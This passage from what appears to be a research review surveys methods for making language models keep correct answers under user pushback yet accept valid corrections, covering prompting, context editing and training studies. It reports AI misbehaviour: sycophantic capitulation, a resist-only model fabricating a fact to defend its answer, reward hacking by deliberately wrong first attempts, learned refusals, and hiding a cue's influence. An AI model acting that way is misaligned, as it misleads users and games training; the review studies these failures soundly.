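A later paper, *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), suggests that CARG's confidence scores don't help, at least in reasoning models. Under the same follow-ups, GPT-5.1 stayed right 98.5% of the time with no intervention, 98.3% with CARG, and 98.9% when random numbers between 0.5 and 1 replaced the confidence scores. These differences are too small to show that random scores are better than real ones. But if the real scores carried useful information, replacing them with random numbers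 should have lowered accuracy.

The scores varied little, ranging from 75% to 100% and averaging 93.5%. The researchers attributed this to overconfidence produced by long reasoning, but the formula probably explains some of it. Four of the five tokens are a fixed phrase, so the model should be almost certain of them. If it then gives its chosen letter a probability of only 50%, the score is still 0.5^(1/5), or 87%. With four options, the most likely letter has a probability of at least 25%, which already gives 76%. Using the letter's probability alone would spread the scores out but wouldn't change their order. A right answer would still have a higher score than a wrong one only 57% of the time, barely better than chance.

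Persuasion also distorts a model's confidence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, measured the average gap between Llama 3.1 8B's confidence and its accuracy on trivia questions. The gap grew from 6.4 points for first answers to 26.4 after a persuasive message, mostly because the model was too confident in its new answer. When they instead trained a small network to estimate confidence from the model's internal state, the gap after persuasion fell to 2.3 points.

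ConfChat, their method for using this estimate, goes beyond prompting by changing how the model chooses each token. It lists the most likely candidates given the original question and those given the current conversation. It scores each candidate in each list by a weighted average of its probability and estimated confidence, then adds the two scores of any candidate that appears in both lists. Suppose the weights are equal and the estimated confidence is 0.8 for Astana and 0.3 for Almaty. If Astana has a probability of 0.9 given the original question and 0.3 given the conversation, its total is 0.85 + 0.55 = 1.40. Almaty, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.7, gets 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70, so the model answers Astana even though Almaty is more likely given the conversation.

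In the persuasion tests, ConfChat did better than CARG, which did better than a prompt reminding the model to be cautious about the user's feedback. Mixing in the original question pulls the answer back toward what the model would have said in a new conversation, which is close to the definition of history independence. It could also do this when the user has supplied a fact the model didn't know, which the persuasion tests don't measure. ConfChat needs access to the network's internals, so it can't be used with closed models.

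### Asking each question on its own

Instead of telling a model how to treat its earlier text, a program can ask again in a conversation that doesn't contain it. Chain-of-Verification, a method that Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this for the claims in a draft. The version that separates the questions most strictly has four steps:

1. The model writes a draft answer.
2. It lists questions that would check the facts in the draft.
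3. It answers each question in a separate prompt that doesn't include the draft.
4. It rewrites the draft to agree with those answers.

If the draft calls Almaty the capital of Kazakhstan, the check might be "What is the capital of Kazakhstan?" The imagined model from the earlier examples would answer Astana nine times out of ten. "Is Almaty the capital of Kazakhstan?" would be a worse check, because it repeats the suspect answer in the new prompt.

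Question decomposition starts before the model drafts an answer. In the version that Radhakrishnan and colleagues studied in 2023, the model splits a question into smaller ones, answers them in separate contexts and combines the results. To decide whether Kazakhstan's capital is further north than Uzbekistan's, it would first identify each capital and then find each city's latitude. The separation isn't complete, because the latitude questions depend on the answers about the capitals. If the model answers that Kazakhstan's capital is Almaty, it will then look for the wrong city's latitude, even in a separate context.

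Models that fail to object to a false assumption often reject it when asked about it separately. Hong and colleagues asked models directly whether such assumptions were true, and the models correctly said no in 51% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. As with GPT-4's false claims about prime numbers, a tendency to say no may explain part of this.

*IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) questions the model separately about every claim in a long answer. Its motivating example is a biography in which the model gets the person's profession wrong and then invents a career to match. Sampling more biographies doesn't reveal the error, because they all contain the same mistake and similar stories. But when asked only about the person's profession, the model gives inconsistent answers.

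The method breaks the biography into single claims and has the model write up to three questions about each one. The same model answers every question several times in a new session. It then estimates what percentage of those answers contradict the claims made up to that point. A claim's faithfulness is 1 minus the average contradiction rate, so an average of 80% gives a faithfulness of 0.2.

Doubt about one claim also adds to the doubt about later claims, by an amount that shrinks exponentially with distance. If the wrong profession adds 0.8 to its own doubt and the decay rate is 0.5, it adds 0.8 × e^(−0.5) = 0.49 to the doubt about the next claim and 0.29 to the one after that. This fits the way a model builds later details on an early mistake. The final uncertainty score also depends on how many other sampled answers support the claim, and it did better than existing measures on two collections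 of long answers.

In biographies, many of little-known people, average faithfulness ranged from 0.68 for Mistral to 0.93 for GPT-4o. On better-known topics, all five models scored above 0.91. Models thus contradict themselves most on the topics they know least about, where users are also least able to notice. A low score doesn't show which answer is right, though, and a model can score high by making the same mistake every time.

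Separate questioning also takes a lot of computation. If a response contains 20 claims and the model answers two questions about each claim five times, it has to generate 200 short answers. That may be worthwhile for a medical summary but hardly for casual chat.

### Leaving out earlier replies

Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to continue the conversation with the model's earlier replies removed. Huang and colleagues tested this on three open reasoning models and GPT-5.2, using real conversations. GPT-5 compared each resulting reply with one written from the full history, and its judgments agreed with those of human judges at least 90% of the time.

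| What the model reads besides the new message | Quality compared with full history |
|---|---|
| User's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | Often equal or better |
| Only the last message and reply | Often equal |
| User's messages, with a placeholder for each reply | Somewhat lower, but about equally on topic |
| Nothing | Much lower |

The summaries also made the new replies about a quarter shorter. When models could see the full text, they tended to revisit their earlier replies instead of answering the new message. Most of the earlier replies in this comparison came from the original conversations, not from the model being tested. When the researchers repeated the experiment with each model's own replies, the placeholder version often did as well as the full history.

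To see what goes wrong when earlier replies stay in the conversation history, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 of GPT-5.2's replies for "context pollution", meaning errors or habits carried over from an earlier reply. It flagged 104 (14.3%), spread over 59 of the 150 conversations. In one case, a user asked for code that groups data with a method called UMAP and later wanted a different method, t-SNE. The model kept a setting that belonged to UMAP, which caused a bug.

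The most common problem (39 cases) was that the model followed an earlier reply's assumptions instead of the user's latest instruction. Another 30 cases involved code. The model repeated a false fact in only 27 cases, or 3.7% of all replies. For someone who mainly asks factual questions, the 3.7% is more relevant than the 14.3%.

Long inputs can degrade replies whatever they contain, so the researchers ran a control on the 96 cases in these three groups. They replaced every earlier reply with random Wikipedia text or random code of the same length, kept the user's messages unchanged, and generated the reply again. The judge no longer flagged any of the cases. In one new reply, GPT-5.2 took the filler for its own work and apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier messages.

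Length alone clearly doesn't cause the problem. But the perfect result is less impressive than it sounds, because an error can't carry over from a reply that has been removed. Some of the cases might also have disappeared if the researchers had regenerated the reply from the original history, but they don't report that comparison. The control also doesn't show that the new replies were good.

Since some messages need the earlier replies and others don't, Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to decide for each message. It estimates the probability *P* that the judge would prefer a reply written with the full history, using features such as the length of the conversation and the content of the new message. The program then subtracts a penalty for length:

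score = *P* − λ × (length of earlier replies / average length).

The filter keeps the replies if the score reaches a set threshold. With λ = 0.1, for example, a message with *P* = 0.5 and a history twice the average length scores 0.3. This filter kept over 99% of the performance of full history while using 87% of the tokens. That 13% reduction is modest, since one-sentence summaries work about as well with far less text, but the filter keeps exact wording available when the user refers to it.

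A more serious problem for factual questions is that removing the model's replies leaves the user's objections in place. In the fourth Kazakhstan conversation, the model would read the question, a placeholder, and then "Surely it's Almaty". In the city-latitude experiment, Gemma yielded to opposing advice far more often when it couldn't see its first answer, so an edit that removes only the influence of the model's own answers could make a model more sycophantic. To get back to the clean prompt, the program also has to remove the objection unless it contains evidence, and a person or a program has to judge whether it does.

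### Having a second model edit the history

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes AC3, a method in which a separate model does that kind of editing. Before each reply, this reviewer first reads only the user's messages and writes down what the user has asked for. It then reads the whole conversation and lists where the assistant's work fits the request and where it doesn't. In the Reset version, if the reviewer finds a problem, the program replaces the conversation with the list of requirements, the work the reviewer approved, and the user's latest message.

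The researchers tested AC3 mainly on tasks that a user reveals piece by piece, the setting in which Laban and colleagues had measured large losses. On 107 conversations about database queries, GPT-5.4 mini scored 56.1% with the full history, 69.2% without the assistant's replies and 75.7% with Reset. On 100 coding conversations, Reset raised the score from 83% to 92%. An ordinary summariser with at least as many calls scored no better than the full history, so extra computation doesn't explain the gains. When told only to summarise faithfully, the summariser flagged no errors in 340 summaries, so it preserved the mistakes.

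The order in which the reviewer reads things was essential. The table shows accuracy on about 20 deliberately hard conversations per task when the program only added the reviewer's notes to the history.

| | Math | Code | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, no reviewer | 60% | 16% | 4% |
| Requirements taken from the user's messages only | 80% | 53% | 32% |
| Requirements taken from the whole conversation | 40% | 11% | 8% |

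When a reviewer read the assistant's replies too early, it adopted their mistakes, and results on two of the three tasks were worse than with no reviewer. Telling it to rely only on what the user had said didn't close the gap. The samples are small and each figure comes from one run, but the drops are large, and they are some of the best evidence that telling a model to ignore text is a poor substitute for removing it. Prompts that tell a model to set aside its earlier replies, or to wait for the full request before answering, have the same problem.

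Some of the math gain may have come from the reviewer simply solving the problem. In a larger set of conversations, its notes on math problems contained the answer 47% of the time. This hardly ever happened with code or database queries.

Reset is also imprecise. When the researchers planted one false and one true statement in each of 126 usable conversations, Reset removed the false one 97.6% of the time but usually removed the true one too. They also deleted 111 naturally occurring passages one at a time to measure the effect on accuracy. Most passages made little difference, and a few caused most of the harm. Reset kept only 5 of the 66 passages they could trace and none of the useful ones. Its benefit seems to come mostly from restating the user's request clearly rather than from judging which passages are harmful.

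In a factual dispute, rebuilding the conversation from the user's messages would keep an encyclopedia entry the user had pasted in. It would also keep the user's mistaken belief that the capital is Almaty, possibly as a requirement.

Users could also edit the history themselves. Barry and Hines (2026), in *Mutable Transcripts*, built a chat program that lets a user request a change throughout the conversation, such as replacing 2021 with 2022 in an earlier question about GDP. The model then rewrites all affected messages, including its own. Seventeen participants, most of them technology professionals, found this clearer and easier than adding corrections, and they were less inclined to start a new conversation. In three sample conversations, the average length fell from 581 to 238 tokens. The study didn't measure whether the answers became more accurate. Nothing shows the model that the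 history was rewritten, so an error introduced during the rewriting would appear to be something the model had said originally.

### When the answer is only in the earlier replies

Removing the assistant's earlier replies can fail completely when they hold information that exists nowhere else. The AC3 paper tested this with a simulated telephone company, where the assistant has to diagnose a customer's problem by running checks whose results appear only on its side of the conversation. Without those results, three models solved none of the cases. They repeated the same checks until they ran out of steps.

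With the full history, the same models solved 68% to 79% of the cases. The gentlest version of AC3, which limits how often it resets the conversation, solved 58% to 72%, and no version beat the full history. With only 19 cases, each run three times, the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the zero scores are not.

Simple factual questions rarely depend on earlier replies in this way, except when the assistant found its answer with a search tool. Deleting the retrieved passage along with the answer would leave the model to rely on what it learned in training, so tool results should stay in the history even when the conclusions drawn from them are removed.

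### Errors that return in every new conversation

Asking again in a new conversation removes errors that came from the old one. It also corrects some random errors, especially if the program asks several times and takes the most common answer. The imagined model that answers "Astana" nine times in ten would give that answer in at least three of five new conversations 99% of the time.

If the model had learned the fact badly and answered Astana only three times in ten, the same procedure would choose the right answer just 16% of the time, which is worse than asking once. Repeated questioning favors whichever answer the model already gives most often. A cleaner prompt can't fix such errors. The model needs a document, a search result or a user who knows better. It then has to accept the correction, so instructions that make it distrust the user would do harm when only the user has the right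 answer.

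## Can training on challenged answers teach a model when to hold and when to change?

Training can partly teach a model when to hold an answer and when to change it. Training on conversations with known right answers can make a model keep its correct answers much more often. If the examples also include wrong first answers, the model can get better at accepting corrections too, whereas a model trained only to resist challenges tends to refuse corrections. Most experiments used small or old models, and few tested whether a trained model responds properly to new evidence.

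### Teaching a model to ignore the user's opinion

The simplest of the early attempts, which date from 2023, taught models that a user's opinion has no bearing on whether a claim is true. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) turned the labels on sentences from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, and invented users who agreed or disagreed with them at random. In one training example, a Stanford professor with a doctorate in linguistics disagrees with the claim that "this movie is great" is positive sentiment, then asks the model for its view. The target reply is that the model agrees with the claim.

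Before training each model, the researchers removed the claims it misjudged when no user gave an opinion. A model that doesn't know whether a claim is true can't predict the target reply from its own knowledge or the user's opinion, so it may learn to answer at random. Without this step, a 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically after training.

One test used absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. The three larger Flan-PaLM models rejected nearly all of them when the user gave no opinion, but usually accepted them when the user claimed to be a mathematics professor and said the sums were correct. After training, these models rejected nearly all the sums in both cases, while the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, accepted every one. On questions with no right answer, such as political ones, training made the four models match the user's view only 4.7 to 10.0 percentage points less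 often.

Every sum in the test was false, so a model that always disagreed would get a perfect score. Wei and colleagues left out true sums because the models couldn't reliably recognise them even without a user's opinion. About half the claims in the training examples are true, so training doesn't reward constant disagreement. But the model learns from these examples that users' opinions are worthless as evidence, which is correct only for users who guess. A model that learned this perfectly would stay 90% confident in Astana even when a usually reliable user objected.

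### Confirming right answers and correcting wrong ones

In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) ran the FlipFlop experiment on ten models and seven tasks, and found that challenging a model's answer lowered accuracy by 17 points on average. They suspected that ordinary training data contain too few challenges to right answers. They then trained a model on challenges to its answers.

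To counter this, they created 10,000 artificial conversations, half with a right first answer and half with a wrong one. For the Kazakhstan question, one conversation would start with Astana, and the model would confirm it after "Are you sure?". Another would start with Almaty, and the model would switch to Astana after the same question. The model learned only from the last reply in each conversation, so it didn't learn to give the wrong first answers.

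The table shows how training on different data changed Mistral 7B. The last column covers the three hardest tasks and the three hardest challenges, which were held out of the training data.

| Training data | Conversations with an apology | Accuracy change after a challenge | Same, hardest tasks and challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | −9.5 | −26.5 |
| One task, one challenge | 0.1% | −17.3 | −27.5 |
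| One task, 40 challenges | 0.0% | −19.4 | −35.1 |
| Three tasks, 40 challenges | 0.0% | −5.7 | −12.1 |
| Three tasks, 40 challenges, plus ordinary instructions | 1.4% | −3.8 | −12.9 |

Training on a single task removed the apologies but increased the loss of accuracy, so a model can stop apologizing and still abandon correct answers. The best version reduced the average loss by 60%, and the loss on the hardest cases by about half. Selecting examples according to what the model already knew, which Wei and colleagues had found essential, did not improve the results further.

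Xie, Wang and colleagues (2023) added preference optimisation in *Ask Again, Then Fail*. They used three types of follow-up: a bare question ("Are you sure?"), a disagreement ("I don't agree with you. Think again.") and a suggested wrong answer. ChatGPT wrote the replies using temporary hints.

Suppose ChatGPT has correctly answered Astana and the user disagrees. Given the hint "Believe yourself", ChatGPT writes a reply that keeps Astana. Given a false hint that the correct answer is Almaty, it writes one that switches. The researchers delete the hints and keep the two replies as a pair, with the reply that keeps Astana as the better one. If the first answer was Almaty, the better reply comes from a hint that reveals the correct answer and the worse one from "Believe yourself".

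They first fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, a small open model, on the better replies. Then they applied direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. For each pair, it increases

β [ln(π(better) / π₀(better)) − ln(π(worse) / π₀(worse))],

where π₀ is the model before this stage, π is the model in training and β controls how far the two may drift apart. This quantity can rise even if the better reply becomes less likely, as long as the worse one becomes less likely still.

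On follow-ups with new wording, the share of right answers the model lost fell from 54.9% to 30.2% after fine-tuning and to 22.1% after the preference stage. The starting figure is unreliable because it averages three tests, one of which was arithmetic, where the untrained model got only about 4% of questions right and so had few right answers to lose. Without that test, the average still fell from 53% to 26%.

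Training also raised the average share of wrong answers that the model corrected, from 15.8% to 27.1%. But this gain came from arithmetic and a coin-flip puzzle that the model answered at chance level. The test closest to ordinary facts is StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require general knowledge. The StrategyQA results, averaged over the three types of follow-up, were as follows:

| Vicuna-7B on StrategyQA | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
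|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.5% | 22.1% |
| After fine-tuning | 43.1% | 30.4% |
| After the preference stage | 21.9% | 15.8% |

Fine-tuning made the model abandon fewer right answers and correct more wrong ones. The preference stage then halved both rates, so part of what looked like better judgment was only a greater tendency to keep any answer. Xie and colleagues suspect this happened because they ranked keeping a right answer above correcting a wrong one.

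### What a model learns if it only resists

The main objection to this kind of training is that a model may learn to reject valid corrections too. Laban and colleagues pointed out that a model trained never to change its answer would score perfectly in their own experiment, since its accuracy couldn't fall. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal tested this objection by training the same models to resist persuasion, to accept it, or to do both.

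The training data came from conversations in which Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B discussed trivia questions for up to four turns. Each model first answered without seeing the other's answer, because otherwise the second tended to copy the first. At every later turn, the program generated several replies. Some tried to persuade through logic, emotion or credibility, while others came from a model told to be receptive or resistant. Each reply started its own branch of the conversation, and a branch ended when the two models agreed.

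The program then scored each reply by adding up the right answers in it and everything that followed:

score = (1 if the reply's answer is right, otherwise 0) + the scores of the replies directly after it.

Suppose one model has answered Astana and the other keeps answering Almaty. If the reply "I disagree, it's Astana" leads to two more right answers, it scores 3. The reply "You're right, it's Almaty" ends the branch and scores 0, so training favors the first reply.

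Taken literally, this formula can also favour stubbornness. If a model has said Almaty and is then told Astana, accepting the correction scores 1 and ends the branch. Refusing scores 0 on its own, but if the other model repeats Astana in two alternative replies, the refusal scores 2. But such pairs can't have dominated the data, given how the trained models behaved.

Examples of justified resistance were more common than examples of justified acceptance, so the researchers discarded some of the resistance examples to balance the two. They tested the models on new trivia conversations, half of which pushed the model from a right answer towards a wrong one and half from a wrong answer towards a right one. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 70B ended with the right answer.

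| Training | Started right | Started wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

The resist-only model accepted hardly any corrections. In one conversation, it said that only Geoff Hurst scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final, and the other model in the conversation objected that Martin Peters had scored too. The resist-only model kept its answer by claiming that Peters's goal was an own goal by a German player. The balanced model accepted the correction.

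Resist-only training didn't help the 70B model keep its right answers, because in some runs the model learned to refuse to answer. The two smaller models kept their right answers at least twice as often after this training, but they accepted only about a fifth of the corrections. Balanced training made both Llama models better at keeping right answers and at accepting corrections. After the same training, Mistral became much better at keeping right answers but slightly worse at accepting corrections (59.2%, down from 65.6%).

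A test that measures only stability would have missed the resist-only 70B model's low accuracy. When a user questioned the models' answers with "I don't think so. Are you sure?", that model's accuracy barely changed, from 43.9% to 43.5%. The untrained model fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. The balanced model was both accurate and stable, starting at 73.2% and ending at 73.4%.

The balanced model apparently switches when the other answer is more plausible given its existing knowledge. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues predicted the 8B model's decisions from six features, including how confident each side sounded. Using only the probabilities the model assigned to its original answer and to the alternative, they predicted 95.9% of the decisions. Adding the other four features raised this only to 96.4%.

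This rule works very well for the imagined model that favours Astana nine to one. The model would keep Astana when a user claims Almaty, and if it had happened to answer Almaty first, it would switch when a user mentions Astana. Its answers would then be nearly independent of history. But a model that had learned the wrong capital would use the same rule to reject a user's correct answer. The training improves how a model uses its knowledge under pressure without teaching it to learn from a user.

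### Rewards for changing an answer

In reinforcement learning, rewarding a model only for a correct final answer isn't enough to teach it self-correction, because it can get the reward by giving its best answer first and then repeating it.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore adds a bonus for improvement. Write *r*₁ and *r*₂ for the scores of the first and second attempts, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The second attempt earns

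*r*₂ + α(*r*₂ − *r*₁),

with α preferably above 1. If α = 2, keeping a right answer earns 1 and correcting a wrong one earns 3. Keeping a wrong answer earns nothing, and abandoning a right one costs 2.

A bonus like this also creates an incentive to begin with a wrong answer. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) observed this on programming tasks, using the reward

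(*r*₂ − *r*₁) + γ*r*₁.

With γ = 0, the reward measures only the improvement between attempts. A wrong attempt followed by a right one earns 1, while two right attempts earn 0, the same as two wrong ones. Training often raised this reward by making the first attempt worse. With γ = 1, only the second attempt counts, and the model didn't learn to correct itself. A factual assistant trained only on improvement could similarly learn to give wrong answers first and then correct them.

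Another option is to reward a change according to what prompted it. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) does this for models that play students with misconceptions. The reward for switching to the right answer is 1 if the feedback addressed the student's actual misconception and −0.5 if it was generic or addressed a different mistake. If the three kinds of feedback are equally common, a model that always switches averages (1 − 0.5 − 0.5)/3 = 0, the same as one that never switches. A model that switches only after relevant feedback averages 1/3.

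This reward comes closest to the definition of evidence sensitivity, because a lucky change to the right answer doesn't earn it. It would need adjusting for an assistant, though. A student who suddenly gets everything right after "Are you sure?" is unrealistic, but it is useful for an assistant to recheck its arithmetic after that question and find an error, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in Huang and Zhang's tests.

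*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) rewards the model for a right final answer and for each reasoning step that brings it closer to that answer. Its training conversations begin with either a right answer that the user challenges or a question that contains a false claim, so the model gets no practice in accepting a valid correction of its own wrong answer.

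The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of reward, because a model's sycophancy score can improve while its accuracy falls. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) trained SmolLM3-3B, the model that had accepted every suggestion in the test by Nee and colleagues, using a method based on the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards an answer for being more common than expected. One version of the reward, tested with a prompt that described the reward, lowered the sycophancy score by 0.24 but also lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points. The score fell because the model had started giving the same answer with and without the user's statement. Another version, which also rewarded accurate predictions of how common each answer would be, lowered sycophancy by 0.19 under an ordinary prompt and raised accuracy by 13 points.

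### Training towards Bayes' rule

A more basic problem with rewarding only right final answers is that it ignores the evidence a model has when it answers. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* argues that whether a model should change its answer depends on that evidence. Good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer, and a user can be right without giving any evidence. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the model is trained to respond the same way to a user who guesses "Astana" and to one who pastes an encyclopedia entry.

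Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, instead check whether a model's stated probabilities fit together. They ask the model how likely an outcome *X* is, and how likely a piece of evidence *E* would be if *X* were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model should assign after seeing the evidence:

P(*X* | *E*) = P(*E* | *X*) P(*X*) / [P(*E* | *X*) P(*X*) + P(*E* | not *X*) P(not *X*)].

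Suppose a model gives a negotiation a 60% chance of ending in a deal. It estimates that 80% of successful negotiations and 40% of failed ones include a friendly message. After a friendly message, its estimate should be 0.48/(0.48 + 0.16) = 75%. If its estimate is 75% when nobody offers an opinion but 90% when the user believes there will be a deal, the user's opinion has added 15 percentage points.

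The researchers used this standard to train Llama 3.2 1B in two ways. The first was fine-tuning on 600 of the model's own estimates that came closest to Bayes' rule. The second was preference optimisation, with the more consistent of two estimates as the better reply. Neither method requires knowing the right answers. The researchers then measured how much opinions shifted the model's log-odds.

| Llama 3.2 1B | Shift from another person's opinion | Extra shift if the opinion is the user's | Total shift |
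|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Preference-trained | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.70 |

A total shift of 1.16 moves a probability of 50% to 76%, and a shift of 0.70 moves it to 67%. Fine-tuning removed most of the user's extra influence, but it also made the model follow anyone's opinion more. With five estimates per question instead of one, fine-tuning raised the total shift from 0.51 to 0.77, while preference training lowered it to 0.34. The evidence is therefore better for preference training, but it comes from only one very small model, tested on forecasts, moral judgments and questions about cultural norms.

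Consistency with Bayes' rule also doesn't guarantee good judgment. If a model thinks a piece of evidence is equally likely whether or not *X* is true, the rule requires no update. A model that wrongly dismissed every encyclopedia entry as irrelevant would therefore still be consistent with the rule. Atwell and colleagues trained towards the same estimate with and without an opinion, so their method teaches the model to give opinions no weight, as the data from Wei and colleagues did.

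Sycophancy can make a model look more rational. In most of the models tested, the user's opinion reduced the error when the model was updating too little, but increased it when the model was already updating too much. Training away sycophancy in a model that updates too little would expose its failure to update enough.

### New kinds of pressure and longer conversations

Gains from this training carry over to new forms of pressure, but they are usually smaller. The best Mistral model in the FlipFlop experiment still lost 12 to 13 points on the hardest tasks and challenges. Those challenges included a user who claimed a doctorate in linguistics and one whose teacher had called the answer wrong.

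The balanced training by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues transferred better. They trained the models only on trivia but also tested them on other question sets, where an opponent argued logically for a false answer over several rounds. The 70B model adopted the false answer 60.8% of the time before training and 22.7% afterwards. The resist-only model adopted it 15.1% of the time, but this test contained only false claims.

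The form of the reply may also matter. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that even a challenge that adds no information can prompt a model to correct itself if the model can reason before answering. *Not One Belief* found no such correction. It also found that for short factual answers, the persuasive effect comes almost entirely from the answer the user names, not from the disagreement. A model trained to give one-word replies to "Are you sure?" may therefore behave quite differently when a user proposes an answer or when it can write at length.

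Training on conversations with a single follow-up can help a model keep its right answers through several. Xie and colleagues trained Vicuna on such conversations, then tested it with all three of their follow-ups in a row. After the third, the untrained model had lost 79.6% of its right answers on StrategyQA, and the trained model had lost 33.3%. The trained model's loss was more than four times what it had been after the first follow-up, and a long chat contains far more than three.

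Errors in updating can also build up gradually. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measured how Llama 3.1 70B revised its estimates during repeated games. At first the updates were about as large as Bayes' rule requires, but later they became too small. So a model that responds correctly to one new fact could still respond too weakly to the tenth. Because the study used games, it does not show that the same happens in factual conversations, but it is a reason to test long ones.

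Balanced training also made accuracy depend less on which model answered first, an effect closer to own-answer influence. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had the stronger 70B model discuss StrategyQA questions with the weaker 8B model. Before training, the pair's final accuracy was 78.5% when the 8B model went first and 73.2% when the 70B model did. With the trained 70B model, this 5.3-point gap shrank to 0.8 points.

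### Can a model yield less and still accept evidence?

The results are less encouraging when a challenge contains valid evidence. Ma and colleagues compared representative training methods and methods applied while the model runs. They often found that reducing how much a model yielded to unsupported challenges also reduced justified corrections, even when they optimised for preserving those corrections too. The size of this trade-off depended on the model and the task.

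Current models show a similar pattern. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* tested Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 with suggested answers that contradicted their own. The model's original answer was right on half of the questions, and on the other half it was wrong and the suggestion would correct it. Opus 5 resisted suggestions from the user far more than Sonnet 5 did, but it also resisted the same suggestions from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. It adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and only 27% of the trustworthy source's, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5.

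Opus 5 might be more confident in its first answers, so that any suggestion would have less effect on it. To rule this out, the researchers took one model at a time and changed its instructions or steered its internal state. These interventions reduced the influence of users and trustworthy sources together, with correlations of 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open ones.

They also looked for a shared mechanism in the weights of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each weight *w*, they estimated how much setting it to zero would raise the loss ℓ on sycophantic replies, meaning how much less likely those replies would become. The estimate is

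−*w* × ∂ℓ/∂*w*.

Researchers protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers and, of the billions of weights in the models, set the 1,000 highest-scoring unprotected ones to zero. The models then yielded less to users, including on new questions and with new phrasings, and their general abilities stayed largely intact. But they also accepted fewer valid corrections from experts, reference works and tools.

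When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the selected weights matched those from the original search. Repeating that original search with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%. The two behaviours therefore seem to share only part of their mechanism, so training may be able to separate them.

After balanced training, both Llama models became better at keeping right answers and at accepting corrections, which suggests that the two behaviors can be partly separated. This is consistent with the trade-off, because the balanced models could decide most cases by checking which answer they already found more plausible. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 had a harder task when a textbook contradicted an answer they were confident in. Testing whether training can teach models to handle such cases would require examples with reliable and unreliable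 sources that sometimes contradict what the model learned, and a reward that depends on the quality of the source.

### What companies have disclosed

Outsiders can rarely tell which training method made a commercial model more or less sycophantic. Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind could report the effect of their data separately because they trained research models with and without it. In preliminary tests, they also found no significant sycophancy in ChatGPT or Google's Bard, but they could only guess that additional fine-tuning or instructions placed before the user's message were the reason.

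Even OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o doesn't separate the effects of the changes combined in that update. A company that wanted to isolate the effect of one method would have to train two models that differ only in that method, which is expensive at the size of a commercial product. It would also have to test both with the same system prompt and publish how often each accepts a valid correction.

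## Does it work to train a model to match the answers it gives without misleading cues?

This training works well against the kinds of cue that appear in the training data and less reliably against others. Three methods train a model to answer a prompt that contains a misleading cue as it would without the cue, and they made most of the tested models less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion. Because the model learns from its own answers, developers don't need to know the right ones, but the methods can't fix an answer that is wrong even without a cue. They can also strengthen sycophancy that a model already has, or teach it to stop mentioning a cue that still influences it.

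### One question with and without a hint

In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, which of four factors increases the risk of lung cancer: saturated fat (A), obesity (B), high doses of beta-carotene (C) or alcohol (D). The right answer is C, but the prompt included the planted hint "According to a leading expert, the answer is A." In its reasoning, the model mentioned a study in which smokers who took beta-carotene got lung cancer more often, and it identified C as the likely answer. It then answered A because the user had said so.

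The model had learned the fact, so it would probably have answered correctly without the hint. In consistency training, the developer uses this by training the model to respond to the hinted prompt as it does to the clean prompt, which is the same question without the hint. Most of the training methods described so far require someone to know which answers are right, but this one only needs pairs of prompts that differ in something the model should ignore.

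A program could also delete hints before the model reads them, but it would have to recognise them first. The hope is that a trained model will ignore hints, including kinds that nobody anticipated.

### Copying the clean response

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method that the later ones build on. The model first answers a question without any hint. A program then adds a hint to the question, for example that the user thinks the answer is B. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give its original response to the hinted question.

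They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 such examples, half of them with step-by-step reasoning, and mixed in 10,000 ordinary instructions so that the model wouldn't forget how to follow requests. The hints came in 64 wordings and at different places in the prompt. With a single wording, the training reduced the effect of other misleading cues by only 20%, compared with 37% for the full set.

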